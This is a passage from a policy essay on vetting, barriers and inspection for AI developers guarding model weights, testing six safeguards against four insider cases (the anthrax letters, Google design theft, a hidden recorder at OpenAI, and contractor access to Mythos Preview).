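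Embedded evaluators are likely to notice things that visitors miss, such as a team that routinely shares a login or switches off an annoying alarm. But they may also become friends with the people they are watching. Their access, and that of the employees who help them, usually depends on the company's goodwill. OpenAI's dismissal of METR's technical contact may have had nothing to do with that work, as the company says, but an evaluator elsewhere could still worry about getting a helpful employee into trouble. METR also mainly studies what models can do and how they behave, which takes different skills from protecting a data centre.

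A federal inspector should be in charge, because only the government can demand entry and order a company to stop. The inspector shouldn't work for the Pentagon, which buys the models, or for the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports. A small independent agency could borrow specialists from the National Security Agency without reporting to it. Auditors assigned by that agency could do most of the routine testing.

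Embedded evaluators should be able to contact the agency at any time without the company's permission. If the company removed an evaluator or reduced their access, it should have to notify the agency and explain why on the same day. The agency could then send its own inspectors to look at whatever the evaluator had been examining.

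## Testing the model against known insider cases

No AI company has operated under the whole system, but four known cases give a rough idea of which parts would catch a dishonest insider. One comes from an Army anthrax laboratory and the others from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

We test each case against the same six safeguards: the automatic disqualifiers, the FBI records check, a clearance investigation, the employer's suitability assessment and peer reporting, barriers, and inspection. We say a safeguard "would have" stopped the person if its rules alone were enough, and "might have" if someone also had to notice a warning and act on it. Catching a thief afterwards doesn't count, because nobody can take back stolen weights.

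### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

Ivins worked at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, where he managed a flask of anthrax spores that the FBI considered the source of the anthrax in the 2001 letters. He died in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

A National Academies committee reviewed the FBI's laboratory work in 2011. It found that the spores in the letters were genetically consistent with the flask, but that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where they came from. The FBI also relied on other evidence, including the unusually long hours Ivins spent in the laboratory at night shortly before the mailings. If the FBI named the wrong man, the case is much weaker evidence about which checks work.

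A panel of behavioural specialists, mostly psychiatrists, studied Ivins's psychiatric records with a federal court's permission and reported in 2010. His history included several serious warning signs:

- He had broken into sorority houses because of a long obsession with the sorority.
- He had harassed a woman who once worked near him and stolen her laboratory notebook.
- In 2000 he told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman.
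- He described his own paranoid thoughts in emails to a former colleague.

None of this made Ivins a restricted person, because the break-ins hadn't led to a conviction and no court had committed him to a mental institution before the letters. He must also have passed the FBI check, since he still worked with anthrax when the checks began in 2003, two years after the attack, and kept his access until late 2007.

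Ivins also held a Secret clearance. The panel concluded that his history would have disqualified him if the Army had known about it, and that the Army could have learned about it by following up his medical records. A more thorough clearance investigation might therefore have stopped him.

A suitability assessment might have done better, since the emails gave at least one former colleague a reason to worry. But his employer would have had to act against one of its leading anthrax specialists. In 2002 the Army learned that he had tested for and cleaned up anthrax outside the containment area without telling his superiors, but he kept his access. Peer reporting wouldn't have helped much at an institution that treated a serious violation this way.

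The locks did not stop Ivins because he had authorized access. A rule requiring two people to be present at night might have stopped him, but growing spores was part of his job, so a second person might not have noticed anything wrong. An inspector would probably have found nothing, because the flask would have looked normal after he removed a small amount.

### Linwei Ding and Google's designs

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its supercomputing data centres. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of taking AI trade secrets. The details of his methods below are allegations prosecutors made in 2024, as reported in ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*.

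About three years into the job, Ding began copying confidential material into Apple's Notes application. He converted the notes to PDFs, which presumably made them look less like company files, and uploaded them to his own Google Cloud account. In roughly a year he uploaded more than 500 files. At the same time, he was secretly working for two AI start-ups in China, one of which he had founded.

Google learned about some of the uploads in December 2023. When an internal investigator questioned him, Ding said he had only wanted a record of his work and didn't intend to leave. That week a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the building three times to make him seem present. Ding soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned by email. Google then discovered that he had pitched his company to investors at a conference, and the FBI searched his house and cloud account.

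The disqualifiers would not have stopped Ding. China isn't on the list of state sponsors of terrorism, and ABC News mentions no earlier conviction. The FBI check would have missed him for the same reasons, unless an intelligence agency already suspected him.

An ordinary security clearance would have kept him out because he was a Chinese national, but it would also have kept out every honest Chinese colleague. An investigation open to non-citizens would have been much fairer, but it would have taken place in 2019, about three years before the alleged thefts. Continuous vetting might have caught him later, since prosecutors say he travelled to China for business meetings in October 2022 and November 2023. The trips alone would have been weak evidence, but an investigator who also found that he ran an undeclared company would have had a much stronger case.

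The colleague with Ding's badge had an obvious chance to report him. They may have thought they were doing a harmless favour, so training should use examples like this one. But by then Google knew about some of the uploads, and the files were gone. Someone would have had to report Ding's second job a year earlier to prevent most of the loss.

Security measures designed for model weights would have done almost nothing to protect these documents. If each of the 500 files were one megabyte, they could all pass through a connection capped at 3.1 megabits a second in about 22 minutes, while a one-terabyte model would take 30 days. So a traffic cap might have stopped Ding from taking a model, but not the designs of the data centres that train one. A law that covers only weights might not have required vetting for his job.

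An inspector testing with an ordinary engineer's permissions might have found the weakness, but might not have thought of using a notes application. A developer that finds a route like this should assume somebody has already used it and search the old logs.

Google's response to the first warning also shows that an employee who has explained away one upload can still make others. A developer should therefore suspend copying permissions before questioning anyone about a transfer of weights.

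### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the hidden recorder

Alfozan had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), on 30 September staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Security footage showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it.

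Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device in San Francisco* (2026) reports allegations that he entered the room on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff allegedly opened an unattended bag and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder. The FBI arrested him four days later.

#### Allegations and proof

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and has not been convicted. The indictment of 27 October charges him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Despite its headline, Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) points out that he is not charged with espionage or stealing trade secrets.

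Prosecutors say they found 540 recordings on one of the engineer's devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. They also say he kept AI-generated transcripts, photographed a confidential partnership document and was often in touch with people connected to the Saudi government. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him for an AI project. Prosecutors also say he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October.

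His lawyers say he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government. They note that he had a naturalisation interview scheduled for November, which is some evidence that he planned to stay. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Prosecutors still maintain that he had trade-secret material on his computer, but an engineer may receive some such material for work, so having it doesn't prove that he stole it.

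OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI made that statement within days of the arrest, so a longer investigation could still find such evidence, but nobody has publicly alleged that he took weights.

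On 24 November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The next day prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

#### What the gates would have done

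If the allegations are true, the select agent disqualifiers would not have stopped Alfozan. Saudi Arabia isn't on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, and his defence says he has had a green card since 2020, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. The reports describe no earlier crime that an FBI records check would have found.

An ordinary clearance would have excluded him because he isn't yet a citizen. A clearance-style investigation open to permanent residents might have stopped him or limited his access. Some of his contacts would have been easy to find, since he had hosted a round table that the Saudi communications minister attended. But knowing officials from one's own country isn't evidence of spying, and a reasonable adjudicator could have approved him. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI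 HQ* (2026) dates one of the recruitment messages to May 2026, ten months after he joined, so only continuing checks could have covered it.

OpenAI had more recent evidence in its own systems. Prosecutors say Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. A suitability reviewer might have asked why an engineer needed this information. The answer could have been innocent, since the company's only Saudi employee might be curious about Saudi visitors. The complaint also cites chatbot prompts about building a voice-activated recorder, but plenty of engineers build gadgets at home. The two sets of questions would have been much more suspicious together than separately, but someone would have had to see both.

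The barriers failed if he entered the room without authorization. A locked door that logged each entry might have stopped him, or at least recorded that he had been inside. None of the controls on weights would have helped, because a recorder on a television doesn't connect to the systems that store them.

A routine check found the device, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays a Financial Times report. Finding it within two days was impressive. But prosecutors say the engineer recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, so earlier checks may have missed a recorder. Federal inspectors would probably have done worse. If they made four surprise visits a year, the chance of at least one falling in a given three-week period would be about one in five, and they would also have to search the right conference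 room.

Whether a vetting law would have covered Alfozan depends on what his job allowed him to do, and the Justice Department describes him only as an engineer. Secret recordings could still help someone steal weights later, for example by revealing who holds the encryption keys or when the company plans to move a model. A developer should therefore search rooms where staff discuss weight security as carefully as server rooms.

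### Mythos Preview and the contractor

In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly gained access through a contractor to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. This was a security failure, but using a model is very different from holding its weights.

A developer can cut off someone who only sends questions to a model through the developer's service, but not someone who has a copy of the weights.

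The amount of data also differs enormously. An intruder who received answers at 50 tokens a second for two weeks without stopping would collect about 60 million tokens, or roughly 240 megabytes of text. That is about one four-thousandth the size of a one-terabyte model, and it would contain none of the weights.

Intruders can still do lasting harm by using the model. If it found a serious flaw in a bank's software, they would still have the answer after the developer closed the account. Sixty million tokens could help train a smaller model in a narrow skill, though they would be far too few to reproduce the whole model. The developer should review every answer the intruders received and warn anyone whose systems they asked about.

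Most vetting would have missed these users, because disqualifiers and FBI checks apply only to people whose names a company submits, and a company wouldn't submit an intruder's name. Vetting the contractor's staff would have helped only if one of them had deliberately let the others in, and even then a records check would probably have found nothing. A clearance investigation would be excessive for someone who can only query a model.

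If employees of the contractor knew that outsiders were using its access, one of them might have reported it, so contractors should have the same reporting channel as the developer's own staff. Better barriers might also have prevented the access. For example, tying each login to a named person and an approved device would make a shared password useless, but it wouldn't stop an authorised person from typing in questions for a friend.

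An inspector might have found the problem by testing the contractor's systems as well as the developer's. A good test would give an outsider everything a former contractor would probably remember, such as web addresses and old login details, and see whether the outsider could reach the model.

### Results at each gate

The table assumes that the FBI was right about Ivins and that the allegations against Alfozan are true.

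| Gate | Ivins | Ding | Alfozan | Mythos Preview users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disqualifiers | Would not: no conviction or commitment | Would not: no ground appears to apply | Would not: permanent resident; Saudi Arabia isn't listed | Would not: intruders don't apply |
| FBI records check | Would not: he kept access after checks began | Would not: no known record | Would not: no known record | Would not: nobody submits their names |
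| Clearance investigation | Might have: the Army could have pursued his medical records | Ordinary clearance would have, through the citizenship rule; an open one might have | Ordinary clearance would have, through the citizenship rule; an open one might have | Would not: too intrusive for people who only query a model |
| Suitability and peer reporting | Might have: a former colleague had worrying emails | Might have: he had a second job | Might have: he asked about meetings outside his work | Might have: if the contractor's staff knew |
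| Barriers | Might have: a second person at night | Would not for documents; might have for weights | Might have: a better-controlled door | Might have: logins tied to people and devices |
| Inspection | Would not: nothing visibly missing | Might have: a test of ways to copy files out | Might have: a search during the recordings | Might have: a test of the contractor's access |

Only the citizenship rule for ordinary clearances would certainly have stopped any of these insiders. It would have excluded Ding and Alfozan on citizenship alone. It would not have excluded Ivins, an American, and it would exclude many honest researchers.

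The FBI check would have stopped none of these four people, because it looks for disqualifying records and none of them is known to have had one. It is still cheap and could stop people who do have such records. The case for spending more on continuing checks is stronger, because Ding's alleged thefts and the known approaches to Alfozan came after their employers had hired them.

Several weak gates can add up to a reasonably strong system. If three gates each had a 30 percent chance of stopping a thief, and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would stop him would be about 66 percent. But gates often fail for the same reason. A manager who protects a star engineer may dismiss a colleague's report, approve an exception to the two-person rule and explain away an inspector's question. That is another reason to give these decisions to different people.

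### Limits of the case evidence

Four cases are far too few to estimate how often any gate would work. They also include only insiders whom somebody noticed. Google's investigators spotted uploads, and OpenAI's staff found a recorder. Because the table leaves out any thieves who avoided such checks, known cases will tend to make employers' own checks look effective.

Even a detected case may never reach a verdict. The Straits Times notes that a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, in 2022 of spying for Saudi officials, but a second employee accused of helping those officials left the United States before prosecutors could charge him. The public therefore knows much more about insiders who stayed than about those who left before they could be charged.

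A developer could roughly estimate how many unauthorised copies of files it misses by comparing two detection methods. Suppose automatic alerts find ten copies in a year and a separate audit finds eight, four of which the alerts had also found. The audit caught 40 percent of the copies that the alerts found. If it caught the same share of all copies, there were about 20 in total. The two methods together found 14, so about six escaped both. The true number is probably higher, because a skilled thief would try to avoid both methods.

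#### Hindsight

Warning signs are much easier to see in hindsight. The behavioural panel studied Ivins after the FBI had named him, and it saw psychiatric records that his colleagues had never seen. Most of those colleagues knew only some of the facts at the time, and many people who send strange emails never hurt anyone.

Even a good warning sign could produce many false alarms. Suppose one of the 8,902 people with approved access to select agents is planning an attack, and a sign appears in 80 percent of attackers but only 2 percent of honest people. It would flag about 178 honest people and have an 80 percent chance of also flagging the attacker. A short interview with everyone flagged might be worthwhile, but suspending them all would be very unfair.

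Researchers could test for hindsight bias by removing the names from old personnel files and mixing the files of a few known insiders with those of many honest employees. Assessors would then try to pick out the insiders without knowing what happened later. If they chose Ivins's file but also chose a third of the honest ones, his warning signs would be much less useful than they seem now.

#### People who never tried

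Like the denial rate, the cases leave out anyone the checks deterred, so the disqualifiers and the FBI check could be more valuable than the table suggests. Continuous vetting could also discourage a foreign intelligence service from recruiting an engineer whose finances the government monitors.

The same argument can excuse almost any ineffective rule, because the rule's supporters can claim that it deters people nobody can observe. A developer could look for indirect evidence by counting how many people turn down a job or give up their access after the developer announces new checks. But most of them would probably have ordinary reasons, such as not wanting to tell an investigator about their debts.
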